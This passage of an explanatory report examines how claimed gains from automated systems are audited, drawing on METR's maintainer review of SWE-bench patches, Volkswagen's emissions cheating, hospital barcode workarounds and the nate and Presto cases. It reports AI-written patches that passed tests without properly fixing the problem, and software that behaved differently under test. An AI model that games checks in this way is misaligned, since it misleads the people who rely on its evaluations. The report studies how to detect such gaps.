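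### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even a grader with no such faults checks only what its tests cover. In March 2026, METR published a study of whether code that passes SWE-bench Verified would satisfy a project's *maintainers*, who normally review each proposed change, or *patch*, and either merge it into the software or ask for more work.

Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest. For the main comparison, the maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the automated grader, and METR counted those that failed as rejected. To check that assumption, the maintainers also reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks, which METR had not picked at random, and found only one task where the grader had rejected acceptable work. This result doesn't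 contradict OpenAI's audit, which looked for tests that could reject a correct repair and concentrated on tasks that a model often failed.

METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers knew that some patches were human-written but not which ones. METR concedes that they may have guessed which were which, since AI code often has a recognisable style and the human patches were already part of the software. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed tests. It asked them to overlook it when a patch didn't include tests of its own, which favoured the AI.

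The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score was 34/68, or 50%. The grader's scores needed no adjustment because all the human patches passed the tests.

On average, the grader's pass rate was 24.2 percentage points above the adjusted acceptance rate and 34.9 points above the unadjusted rate. The average rates in this table follow from those two gaps and the baseline.

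| | Automated grader | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written patches | 100% | 68% |
| AI-written patches | 57.6% | 22.7% |
| AI-written patches, adjusted | 57.6% | 33.4% |

The adjustment depends on a baseline from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in that baseline. With so few patches, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere between about 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. The baseline would have to be about 39% to remove the gap, so the gap's existence is much more certain than its size. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

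Maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, for breaking other parts of the software and for failing to fix the problem. The last reason is the most damaging for the benchmark, because its tests were supposed to check whether the patch fixed the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

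To test whether the maintainers were just fussy about details, METR lowered the bar and counted a patch as a success if it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches cleared that bar, but the AI patches still passed at only around half the rate the automated grader gave them.

For an audit of gains, the rate of improvement matters more than the level of performance, and the evidence on the rate is thin. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. The study shows that the benchmark overstated how much of the code was ready to use, but it doesn't clearly show that the benchmark overstated the rate of improvement.

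METR also cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. It adds that better instructions might fix many of the problems, and that newer models might do better anyway. The Decoder's report that about half of the patches that passed "would never get merged" goes further than METR's claim, because many might have been merged after revision.

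A smaller study from 2025 shows how much the choice of standard matters. METR's *Research Update* describes 18 tasks from projects in its trial of AI tools with experienced developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, but none of the 15 patches that METR's staff reviewed was ready to merge. Four of those 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, a fault that the 2026 study ignored. The staff estimated that these four needed an average of 26 more minutes of work, on tasks that had taken people an average of 1.3 hours, so a score of zero would have understated their value.

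### Diesel cars on the road

The best-known case of a system behaving differently under test involves car emissions. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where a car on rollers follows a fixed pattern of speeds. In spring 2013, engineers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, fitted three diesel cars with portable equipment and drove them on roads in California. Two of the cars were Volkswagens. One emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory.

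The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road. This made it hard to blame the equipment or the ordinary difference between laboratory and road driving. The road tests showed a discrepancy but not its cause. Regulators pressed Volkswagen for an explanation, and a software update failed to fix the problem. In September 2015, the company admitted that its software recognised the laboratory test and fully reduced emissions only during it. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

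Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed it, however accurate the instruments. The European Union began requiring road tests for new car models in 2017, but manufacturers can also design cars for a road test with published rules.

### A sepsis alert in hospitals

An independent standard can also expose an unintended gap between reported and actual performance. Epic, which sells software for patient records, supplied hospitals with a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The usual measure for such a model is the chance that it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and got 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary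 Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). At the alert level they studied, the model flagged 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

Much of the difference came from what counted as a successful prediction. When Wong and colleagues included scores from up to three hours after sepsis began, the result rose to 0.80. A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), found that the model did about as well as guessing when the study counted only scores from before doctors began acting on a suspicion of sepsis. The model seems to have relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which are of little use as a warning.

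Epic had revised the model by then. In 2022, the news site STAT reported that the new version used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, relied less on doctors' antibiotic orders and came with advice to train it on each hospital's own data. The 2021 figures are therefore for a version that Epic has since replaced, and results from one hospital may not hold at another that has trained the model on its own data.

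The alerts may still have helped patients despite predicting poorly. In a randomised trial in the emergency department of a Cleveland hospital, patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner when staff and pharmacists saw warnings from an early version of the alert.

### Noisy experts and imperfect standards

Experts can also be unreliable. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. When OpenAI's engineers and AI agents reviewed the same SWE-bench Pro tasks, their descriptions of the faults overlapped in only 74% of cases.

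How much this matters depends on the comparison. Human reviewers have their own s and f, so the formula for automated graders applies to them too. If they don't know which version of a system produced the work, they should make the same kinds of error on both. On average, their errors will then make a real gain look smaller and cannot create a false one, though a small sample can still mislead by chance. At the support centre, reviewers could read a mixture of transcripts from before and after the upgrade, with the dates and the software's verdicts removed. If they saw a clear improvement, inconsistent judgement would be unlikely to explain it.

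METR's problem was harder because it compared the maintainers with an automated grader that has different error rates, so it needed the human patches to estimate the maintainers' s. The 31 failed patches give a rough idea of f, but they were few and METR did not choose them at random. A set of plausible patches known to be wrong would have measured f better.

Blinding cannot help if the experts' standard is only a stand-in for the target outcome. A maintainer judges a fix by the project's style and long-term needs, while a user may only want the fault gone. METR notes that large, established projects have unusually high standards, and that these may change as AI writes more of the code. Recording the reason for each rejection makes the results more useful, because a company that needs a one-off script can ignore rejections over style but not rejections of code that doesn't work.

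An imperfect second standard is still informative if its errors are unrelated to those of the first and nobody has optimised the system for it. But reviewers who know that a patch has passed the tests may defer to the grader and repeat its errors. And if a developer trains a model on reviewers' verdicts, their approval becomes another score to maximise. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the large "gold" model could reveal over-optimisation only because the language models had been trained against a different grader.

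## Watching how people work around and make up for the system

Re-scoring a system's output does not show what people did to make the system usable. Suppose a hospital scanner cannot read a patient's torn wristband, so the nurse scans a spare copy of the barcode that hangs by the door. The computer records a normal, successful scan, with no sign that the nurse used a copy. In a *field audit*, observers watch the work and compare what they see with the written procedure. Some of the most detailed examples come from hospitals that use barcodes to check that each patient gets the right medicine.

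### How a field audit works

The auditor first sets out the prescribed procedure. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) lists seven steps. The nurse scans a staff badge, collects the medicines, checks the labels against an electronic list, scans the medicines, scans the patient's wristband, gives the medicines and records that the patient has had them. If a drug, dose or patient doesn't match the doctor's order, the computer gives a warning, and the nurse can either correct the mistake or override the warning and enter a reason.

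Observers then *shadow* staff, following one person through a round or a shift and writing down what the person does, when, and what the screen shows. Afterwards, they compare their notes with the procedure and ask the person about each departure from it. Staff may not mention a habit in an interview because they no longer notice it, so observers need to see it for themselves and then ask the reason, which they could otherwise only guess.

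An *override log*, the computer's record of every time someone went ahead without a confirming scan, helps the auditor decide where to look. Koppel and colleagues read the reasons that nurses had entered and used them to plan further observations and interviews. If one ward's log often lists missing wristbands, an observer can go there at the time of day when most of those entries occur. A ward with hardly any overrides is also worth visiting, because its staff may have found a way to get scans accepted without doing the intended check.

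### Fifteen workarounds in five hospitals

From 2003 to 2006, Koppel and colleagues studied a 470-bed teaching hospital in the American Midwest and four East Coast hospitals with 929 beds in total. They made 62 structured observations and shadowed 31 nurses, at one hospital in each region. They interviewed 29 nurses, along with pharmacists and managers, and sat in on staff meetings about the barcode system. At the Midwestern hospital, a team that included nurses, pharmacists, doctors and engineers mapped how each step could go wrong and found 202 possible failures, 92 of them related to the barcodes. The researchers also used a month of override logs from the four East Coast hospitals.

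The researchers checked hospital policies to confirm that each practice broke the rules, and ended up with 15 types of workaround. Seven leave out a step, such as scanning the patient. One puts the steps in the wrong order, as when a nurse records a dose before the patient has swallowed it. The other seven change or add a step, such as scanning the same packet twice when the dose needs two packets, which goes wrong if the second packet holds a different strength.

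Koppel and colleagues also identified 31 probable causes of the workarounds, of which 11 were technical and 12 organisational. The rest concerned the task, the patient or the surroundings. Batteries ran out, carts did not fit through doors, and the pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets when the scanner would accept only one 40 mg tablet. Some medicine barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan the barcode. The researchers linked one workaround, not scanning the medicine, to 19 of the 31 causes, so replacing every battery would not have eliminated it.

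Nurses overrode the system for 31,772 of the 307,698 doses in the logs, or 10.3%, counting only overrides with a reason clear enough to classify. For patient identification, the figure was 6,035 out of 142,203, or 4.2%. The reasons are often uninformative. For more than three-quarters of the medication overrides, the logs recorded only that the barcode would not scan, not whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault.

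The logs also missed most types of workaround. Koppel and colleagues list the sources of evidence for each of the 15 types, and the logs appear for only three, while direct observation appears for 13. An auditor with only the logs would have known roughly how often nurses overrode the system but very little about how they worked around it.

The barcodes presumably still prevented some errors. In a later year, nurses at the four East Coast hospitals apparently responded to 23,828 warnings, or nearly four for every thousand scans, by switching to a different drug or patient instead of overriding the warning.

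### From a torn wristband to the wrong patient

Nurses' use of copied patient barcodes shows how an ordinary obstacle can defeat the system's purpose. Patients chew their wristbands, soak them or take them off. The cart that holds the computer may be too big for the room, and the patient may be asleep. Nurses responded by copying patients' barcodes and attaching the copies to doorjambs, clipboards, supply rooms and even the scanner. Some wore several patients' barcodes on a sleeve.

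Suppose a nurse is carrying medicines and copied wristband barcodes for two patients, Ahmed and Brown. At Brown's bed, the nurse picks up Ahmed's tablets and scans the copy of Ahmed's barcode. The computer finds that they match and records a correct dose for Ahmed, but Brown has swallowed the tablets. A scan of Brown's wristband would have set off a warning. Instead, the computer only compares two things that the nurse brought into the room. If the hospital's headline metric were the share of doses with a completed scan, this dose would count as a success.

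The two patients are invented, and Koppel and colleagues do not report such a case. They matched each workaround with the errors it could cause, but did not count errors or harm.

### What changed when the barcodes arrived

Ideally, an observer studying what a system changes should start before it is introduced. Patterson, Cook and Render (2002), in *Improving Patient Safety by Identifying Side Effects from Introducing Bar Coding*, did this in hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One trained observer watched seven nurses for 21 hours at one hospital before bar coding began, and 26 nurses for 60 hours at three hospitals afterwards. The later visits took place between one week and 13 months after the introduction, so they included a period when staff had settled into new habits. The observer promised the nurses that managers would receive nothing that could lead to punishment,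 and collected no data on medication errors.

The researchers grouped 67 short episodes by theme and identified five side effects. One was confusion about the software's automatic actions. The software removed some drugs from the list a few hours after they were due, even if the patient had not had them. In the cases the observer saw, the nurses noticed and gave the drugs, but they said the removals created a new way to miss a dose.

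Coordination between nurses and doctors also got worse. Doctors used to read the paper medication record at the bedside. In a later discussion group, all seven junior doctors said they did not routinely look at a patient's medication orders in the new system because it took too long. They estimated that they had reviewed each patient's orders about three times a week at another hospital that used paper records. A hospital that counted only mistakes at the bedside would not notice that it had lost this check.

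When wards were busy, nurses skipped steps. Every nurse typed in at least one patient's number instead of scanning the wristband. They all believed that typing seven digits was quicker than wheeling the cart into the room. Some also stayed out because patients who saw them tended to ask for things, and they wanted to concentrate on another safety check, which was looking for wrong medicine orders.

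The fourth side effect resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, though no bonus was involved. The software made nurses type an explanation for late doses, and several worried that managers could now easily compare their punctuality. One nurse thought colleagues would put off other urgent work to give medication on time. Before the barcodes were introduced, the observer had seen nurses interrupt a medication round for such work, including fixing the restraints of a patient at risk of falling. Patterson and colleagues did not establish that nurses later stopped doing this, and called for more research.

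Finally, unusual tasks became harder. Some patients take a steroid in doses that shrink every few days. A doctor used to be able to write such an order as a single note, and a pharmacist estimated that approving it took less than a minute. Once the new system was in use, the observer watched a pharmacist spend 17 minutes splitting one order into 14 so that nurses could scan each dose. This is compensating behaviour, and an observer who watched only the nurses would have missed it. This is only one case, though, and better software could remove the problem.

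### The link between workarounds and errors

A Dutch team, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018), measured whether workarounds lead to mistakes, which neither American study did. In *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, they analysed 5,793 doses given to 1,230 patients in four hospitals, using observers who recorded both workarounds and errors. The odds of an error were about three times as high when the nurse used a workaround (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78).

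The odds are the number of doses with an error divided by the number without, so tripling them does not quite triple the error rate. If 10% of doses without a workaround had an error, the odds would be 10 to 90, or 0.111. Multiplying that by 3.06 gives 0.34, which corresponds to an error rate of about 25%. With a starting rate of 2%, the same odds ratio gives an error rate of about 6%.

Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, describe the method in more detail and use the same data to look for causes. Three pharmacy students, who had first passed an exam in observation, accompanied 272 nurses. The nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly what the students were recording. After each round, the students compared their notes with the local procedures. They found at least one workaround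 in 3,633 of the doses they observed, or 62.7%. (The summary of the 2018 paper gives 66%, which does not fit this count.) Breaches of procedure, such as not scanning anything, made up 36% of the workarounds. Another 28% involved the patient's barcode, for instance because the patient had no wristband.

Workload had the strongest association with workarounds. On wards with at least six patients per nurse, the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high as on wards with five or fewer, although the confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 10.8. Workarounds were also more likely on evening rounds than on morning ones. The researchers found no significant association between workarounds and a nurse's experience or the share of medicines with a barcode.

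This makes the threefold odds of error harder to interpret. Overwork could cause both workarounds and errors, and a statistical adjustment can account only for factors that the researchers measured. Of the errors, 78% were doses that the patient never got. Skipping a scan could lead to a missed dose if the nurse also skips the list on the screen, but being rushed could also make a nurse both skip the scan and forget the dose. The study is good evidence that errors are more common where nurses use workarounds, but weaker evidence that banning workarounds would prevent those errors.

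### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

Staff can also make a system look good by doing work that the system's description leaves out. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins followed the introduction of Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that estimates which emergency patients are likely to develop sepsis, at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina. It is separate from the Epic model that Wong and colleagues tested in Michigan.

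The team that designed the programme chose the hospital's rapid response nurses, rather than the emergency staff, to receive the warnings, sort them and discuss them with the emergency doctors. According to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, experience with an earlier alert had suggested that front-line staff already had too many alerts to be the right people to receive more.

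At first, many of the doctors did not know what the programme was for or why a nurse was calling. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, a study based on staff accounts, reports that nurses heard some doctors say they feared more liability for how they treated sepsis. Doctors sometimes asked the nurses to explain a risk score, although the software gave no explanation. The nurses also had to tell doctors, who ranked above them, about patients who might need attention. Elish and Watkins use the term "repair work" for how the nurses managed this hierarchy and thought about how to present each score. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a talk based on the same research, adds that the nurses drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules.

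Any improvement in sepsis care therefore came from the software and the nurses together. A second hospital that bought the software and sent its warnings to a pager might get much less from it. Duke openly created the nursing role, so it was not passing off hidden workers as automation. But a report of the model's accuracy alone would leave out the nurses' work, which was much of what made the model useful. If the report gave only patients' outcomes, readers would credit the software with the nurses' skill.

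An auditor could record how many warnings the nurses pass on, hold back or have to explain, and how long they spend on each. If different nurses cover different shifts, the auditor can also compare their results. A large difference between nurses with similar patients would suggest that the results depend heavily on who handles the warnings.

The same approach works for staff who correct an AI system's writing. The auditor keeps the first draft, compares it with the version that went out, and times the checking and rewriting. Suppose the support centre's software drafts 1,000 replies a month, and the centre claims that each draft saves five minutes of typing, or 5,000 minutes a month. If staff spend two minutes reading each draft and another ten rewriting each of the worst 200, that takes 4,000 minutes, so the centre saves 1,000 minutes, a fifth of what it claims.

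### When people stop checking

People may also respond to a system by taking less care. The hospitals in Koppel and colleagues' study required nurses to compare each label with the electronic list before scanning, but some relied on the scanner's alarm alone, which Koppel and colleagues attribute to a "false sense of security". Some hospitals also required a second nurse to confirm high-risk drugs, but that nurse sometimes confirmed them without looking.

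A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a nurse who reads the label catches 80% of wrong doses, and the scanner catches 90%. If their misses are unrelated, the share of wrong doses that gets past both is

(1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.9) = 0.02, or 2%.

If the nurse stops reading labels, the share of wrong doses that get through rises to 10%. That is still half the 20% that got through before the hospital had scanners, but the hospital has gained only 10 of a possible 18 percentage points. If the scanner caught only 70% of wrong doses, 30% would get through, and patients would be worse off than before the scanners. When a person stops checking, the gain becomes a loss if the machine catches less than the person did. If the machine catches much more, letting the person stop may be a sensible use of time.

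People can also place too much trust in the records a system produces. *Complexities and capabilities of Scan4Safety in NHS hospitals* examines a programme that uses barcodes to identify patients and track implants in English hospitals. Some clinicians scanned items after using them, when it was too late for a warning to help. Training helped, but one interviewee said complacency returned after a few months. The study warns that staff may assume a wristband is correct when it isn't, or that the implant data is complete when clinicians have not scanned every implant. A hospital that searched this data for patients with a faulty implant could then miss some of them.

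Relaxed checking may be more dangerous with AI than with barcode scanners, because a scanner usually gives some sign when it cannot read a label, while a language model's wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. The barcode studies cannot show how much more dangerous it is. An auditor can test for relaxed checking by adding drafts with known errors to the support centre's queue and stopping any that staff approve before they reach a customer. On a ward, this test would need a simulated patient. The share of drafts that staff approve unchanged is a weaker sign, because it also rises when the drafts get better. A missed error doesn't prove that staff have lost the skill to spot it, since they may not have looked.

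### Repair, hazard or sign of bad design

Patterson and colleagues recorded one workaround that fixed a problem, created a hazard and pointed to bad design. A patient arrived on a short-staffed ward with continuing chest pain, and a doctor ordered two drugs for immediate use. The nurse expected the order but could not find it in the barcode system, which displayed drugs only after a pharmacist had approved them. He found both orders in another program, took one of the drugs from a different patient's drawer and gave it immediately.

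This was a repair in one sense, because it got an urgent drug to the patient. But it bypassed the pharmacist, who would have checked for allergies and dangerous combinations. It also left a false record. The nurse could not enter the dose until the drug appeared on the list, and when he scanned it several hours later, the computer recorded that time as the time of the dose. Correcting the time took a long series of steps in a separate program. A colleague relying on the record could have given the next dose too late, or repeated the first dose if they looked before it was entered.

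All of this happened because the system's design did not account for emergencies. The department was already planning a new version that would let nurses document urgent verbal orders before a pharmacist approved them. A rule against borrowing drugs would have stopped the workaround without fixing the design.

To judge a workaround, the auditor needs to know what the skipped step was meant to prevent and whether anything else still prevents it. The auditor also needs to know what obstacle led staff to skip the step, because if the organisation bans the workaround without removing the obstacle, staff will probably find another way round it. The table covers these points for four cases from the American studies.

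| Workaround | Obstacle | Effect on the safeguard | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving an urgent drug before the pharmacist approves it | The order is not yet on the list | Removes the allergy check and falsifies the time | Allow it in emergencies, with a way to record the true time |
| Scanning a copied wristband | Damaged wristbands, large carts, sleeping patients | Removes the check on who the patient is | Stop it, and fix the wristbands and carts |
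| Typing the patient's number | Unreliable scans, or no time to move the cart | Depends on whether the nurse reads the number from the patient's wrist or from a list | Find out which, then make scanning quicker |
| Muting the alarm | Noise that disturbs patients | Removes the audible warning | Provide a warning that staff will notice and patients can sleep through |

Koppel and colleagues reached a similar view. They found no malicious workarounds and doubted that repeating the rules or adding new ones would help much. They thought following the policy should nearly always be easier than working around it. The problem extends beyond the hospitals they studied. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative studies, found that a poor fit between the technology and the clinical routine could easily undermine the benefits of barcodes.

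### Few sites and uncertain rates

Field audits cover few places because watching people is slow. Patterson and colleagues had a baseline from only one hospital, and all three of their hospitals had been willing to take part. They were also looking for harmful side effects, so their list cannot show whether the barcodes did more good than harm. The Dutch researchers studied only four of the eight hospitals in the country that used such systems when they planned the study.

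People also behave differently when someone is watching. Koppel and colleagues argue that nurses would have followed the rules more closely than usual while being observed, so the real number of workarounds was probably higher. That is plausible for rule-breaking, but observation may increase compensating behaviour. An employee who knows an auditor is watching might correct a draft more carefully than usual, which would lead the auditor to overestimate the hidden work and underestimate how often checking is relaxed.

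Estimates of how often people work around the system are especially weak. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of doses in the American logs, while the Dutch observers saw a workaround in 62.7%. The studies took place in different countries about ten years apart, and an override is not the same thing as a workaround, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is real. Observers may also disagree about what to count. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier research, sometimes used the suggested cause of a practice to determine whether it was a workaround. For example, it counted failing to check an identity band when the obstacle was the time the check took. Koppel and colleagues add that some workarounds may have become accepted practice, in which case their study would not have counted them.

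Rare practices are easy to miss. If nurses use a dangerous shortcut for one dose in 500, an observer who watches 300 doses has a 55% chance of never seeing it (0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). The chance is higher if only one or two nurses use the shortcut, because the observer may be following somebody else. A few days of observation on a ward can therefore prove that a workaround exists but cannot rule one out. To get a usable estimate of how often it happens, the auditor has to choose shifts and staff at random and watch many people rather than the same few for longer.

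## Investigations of single cases

A field auditor needs permission to watch people work, and an organisation that knows its figures are false is unlikely to give it. Regulators, prosecutors and journalists can investigate without permission. They usually begin with a suspicion about one company and compare its public claims with internal messages, investor presentations and what insiders tell them. In two recent American cases, the headline metric was in effect an *automation rate*, the share of orders that software completes without human help. US authorities say both companies relied on overseas workers without properly telling investors. Unlike the nurses in the hospital studies, who improvised their unrecorded work, these workers were hired to do it.

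### The shopping app nate

The New York start-up nate offered an app that finished online purchases for its users. After a customer tapped "buy", the app would choose the item's size, enter the address and payment details and confirm the order. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did all this. In April 2025, federal prosecutors announced fraud charges against Saniger, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed a civil case. Both cases were still at an early stage in June 2026, so the authorities' account of nate remains unproven.

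In its complaint, the SEC (2025) alleges that Saniger raised more than $42 million by misleading investors. In February 2020, an investment fund employee asked about nate's failure rate "today", meaning how often a human had to get involved. Saniger replied that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% for nate's target customers. According to the complaint, people, including contract workers overseas, were completing virtually every order by hand at the time. In June 2021, the month nate closed its next funding round, an employee told Saniger in an internal message that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

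Saniger's answer came with conditions that should have prompted more questions. The rate he gave excluded failures such as declined cards and out-of-stock goods, and it assumed "a user base that fairly represents the entire world", so it was not a record of actual orders. The investor could have asked for a count of the previous month's orders, split by who or what had completed them.

Prosecutors from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York say in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that nate had a dashboard of automation figures. They allege that Saniger restricted access to it and told people the data was a "trade secret". The SEC adds that he ordered the automation engineers not to tell other employees how the AI was progressing. If so, interviews with most of nate's staff would have revealed little about the AI's progress.

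The same investor also tried the app, and the purchase appeared to go through. This checked the outcome but not the process, so it could not show who had placed the order. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded, and that he gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that staff could promptly complete any later orders from those people. As with Volkswagen's cars, the test conditions differed from ordinary use. A purchase from an account that nate did not recognise would have avoided the special treatment. Timing it might also have raised doubts, because Saniger had told another investor that an order took 10 seconds on average, and the SEC says manual processing took substantially longer.

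According to the SEC, from autumn 2021, after the investors had paid, simpler programs called bots completed a significant portion of nate's orders, but only on websites for which nate had specifically trained them. An auditor who first measured the automation rate in 2022 could therefore have found some real automation and wrongly taken it as support for the earlier claims.

In June 2022, the technology news site The Information questioned nate's use of AI, almost three years before the authorities brought charges. The company failed to complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023.

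The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, Saniger had pleaded not guilty to one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, and the criminal court had set a status conference for 5 November 2026. The civil case had moved more slowly because the SEC had to serve the papers in Spain. Quinn Emanuel describes this as the first case over claims about AI to head for trial instead of a settlement, so a court may test the government's evidence in such a case for the first time.

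### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold fast-food restaurants a system called Presto Voice, which took spoken orders from customers in their cars. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) is a settled order, so it contains formal findings, although Presto neither admitted nor denied them.

In presentations to investors during 2022 and January 2023, Presto reported "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants. It also claimed "non-intervention" rates above 95%. The SEC found that both terms referred to orders completed without help from the restaurant's staff, so an order entered by a worker elsewhere would still count toward both rates.

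In the first version of Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text and showed it to a worker at another site, often in the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order, and the software converted the confirmation back into speech. The table gives the SEC's findings for each version of the system.

| Technology | Period | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Bought in from another company, Hi Auto | From November 2021 | Some human support, of unknown extent |
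| Presto's own, original version | September 2022 to at least December 2023 | Off-site workers entered every order |
| Presto's own, later version, at a few pilot sites | June 2023 to at least December 2023 | Off-site workers entered about 70% of orders |

The 95% to 99% figures came from restaurants that used Hi Auto's technology, so comparing them with the 100% human entry in the second row would be wrong. The SEC objected that Presto had not disclosed whose technology produced the rates at those restaurants and had not independently verified the supplier's data.

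The mismatch is clearer for Presto's own technology. In December 2023, the company disclosed that restaurants using it had an average non-intervention rate of 85%, and that only some reached 95%. The earlier claim may therefore have been too high even by Presto's own definition. The rate at most of those restaurants was zero by the ordinary meaning of "automated".

The support centre's resolution rate has the same weakness, because it ignores work that staff do in other queues. Presto's non-intervention rate is still useful to a restaurant owner, because it measures how much work the restaurant's staff no longer have to do. But it doesn't show whether Presto can take more orders without hiring more people, which is what an investor wants to know.

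Much of the SEC's evidence came from executives' messages. In January 2022, one wrote that accuracy could reach "95% or more with humans". In October 2022, another warned against using "automation rate" with customers because the term implied that nobody was supervising the system. Three months later, an executive objected that Presto was quoting 95% accuracy to investors while "AI is doing NONE of the work". An outsider could hardly have worked this out from the published figures. An analyst who covered Presto's shares thought the rates meant that no human was involved, and did not learn how much people did until November 2023.

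Presto corrected its account in stages after it learned of the investigation. In October 2023, it disclosed that off-site workers entered and checked orders. In November, it said that more than 70% of orders needed these workers. In December, it explained that this figure applied only to the few sites with the newest version, and that the share was 100% at most of the others. The November correction had given the wrong impression of most restaurants, so an audit needs to check which sites even a corrected figure covers.

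The January 2025 order requires Presto not to violate the same rules again. Perera (2025), in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*, describes the settlement as non-monetary, and the SEC says it considered Presto's financial condition. The order states that Presto understood that the terms it used were likely to mislead, but the main provision applied in the order requires only negligence, so the SEC did not have to prove intent to deceive. A week before the order, Presto (2025) announced that a group of investors had bought its assets and would continue the business as a private company.

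### Inflated token use at Amazon and Meta

In 2026, journalists described a different kind of false gain at Amazon and Meta, where some employees reportedly ran AI tools only to raise their usage scores. The scores counted *tokens*, the small units of text or other data that a language model processes. The practice became known as "tokenmaxxing".

The Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*, from May 2026, reports that Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and had begun tracking token use on internal leaderboards. Employees could create AI agents with a tool called MeshClaw, and some said colleagues were giving these agents unnecessary work to raise their totals. Amazon had told staff that the token figures would not affect performance evaluations, but several employees believed managers were watching the figures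 anyway. If the accounts of unnecessary work are accurate, employees gamed the metric for a reward they only suspected existed.

All the employees in that article are unnamed, and those who described the padding attributed it to other people. Amazon said in a statement that MeshClaw helped thousands of staff automate repetitive tasks each day. The company had also restricted the usage statistics so that only the employees themselves and their managers could see them.

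Later that month, Amazon dropped its KiroRank leaderboard. Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI* quotes Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president: "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." A company spokesperson said that employees had built KiroRank informally and that it was never meant to encourage using AI for its own sake. According to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, Treadwell also said that the leaderboard had created extra costs. His statements give the anonymous accounts some support, because a senior manager had little reason to admit the problem if it did not exist, but they don't show how many people took part.

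One Meta employee built the company's leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", using company data. Munis (2026) reports that it tracked more than 85,000 employees, listed the 250 who used the most tokens and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* adds that staff used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that some left agents running for hours to raise their numbers. Both articles rely on The Information, so they count as one source.

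The leaderboard disappeared two days after that first report. According to the closing notice, which Fortune quotes, it was "a fun way for people to look at tokens" and closed because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta declined to answer Fortune's questions. Shopifreaks' *Meta’s Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down* (2026), a secondary account, cites a company spokesperson who said the employee, not Meta, had decided to remove it.

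Token use is easy to inflate. Sixty trillion tokens in a month among 85,000 people is about 700 million per person, while a prompt of one or two sentences takes about 30. Nearly all of the total must therefore be material that the software reads and writes as it works, and an agent can keep reading and writing unattended.

Even if nobody inflates it, a token count measures what the company spends, not what it gets done. If two engineers repair the same fault, one with 2 million tokens and the other with 20 million, the second ranks higher on the leaderboard, although the company paid for ten times as many tokens. An engineer who finds a cheaper way to use the tool drops in the ranking. Token counts may help a company control costs, which Amazon says is why it still tracks them, or find out whether staff have tried the tools. They cannot show whether AI use raised output, because that requires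 measuring output.

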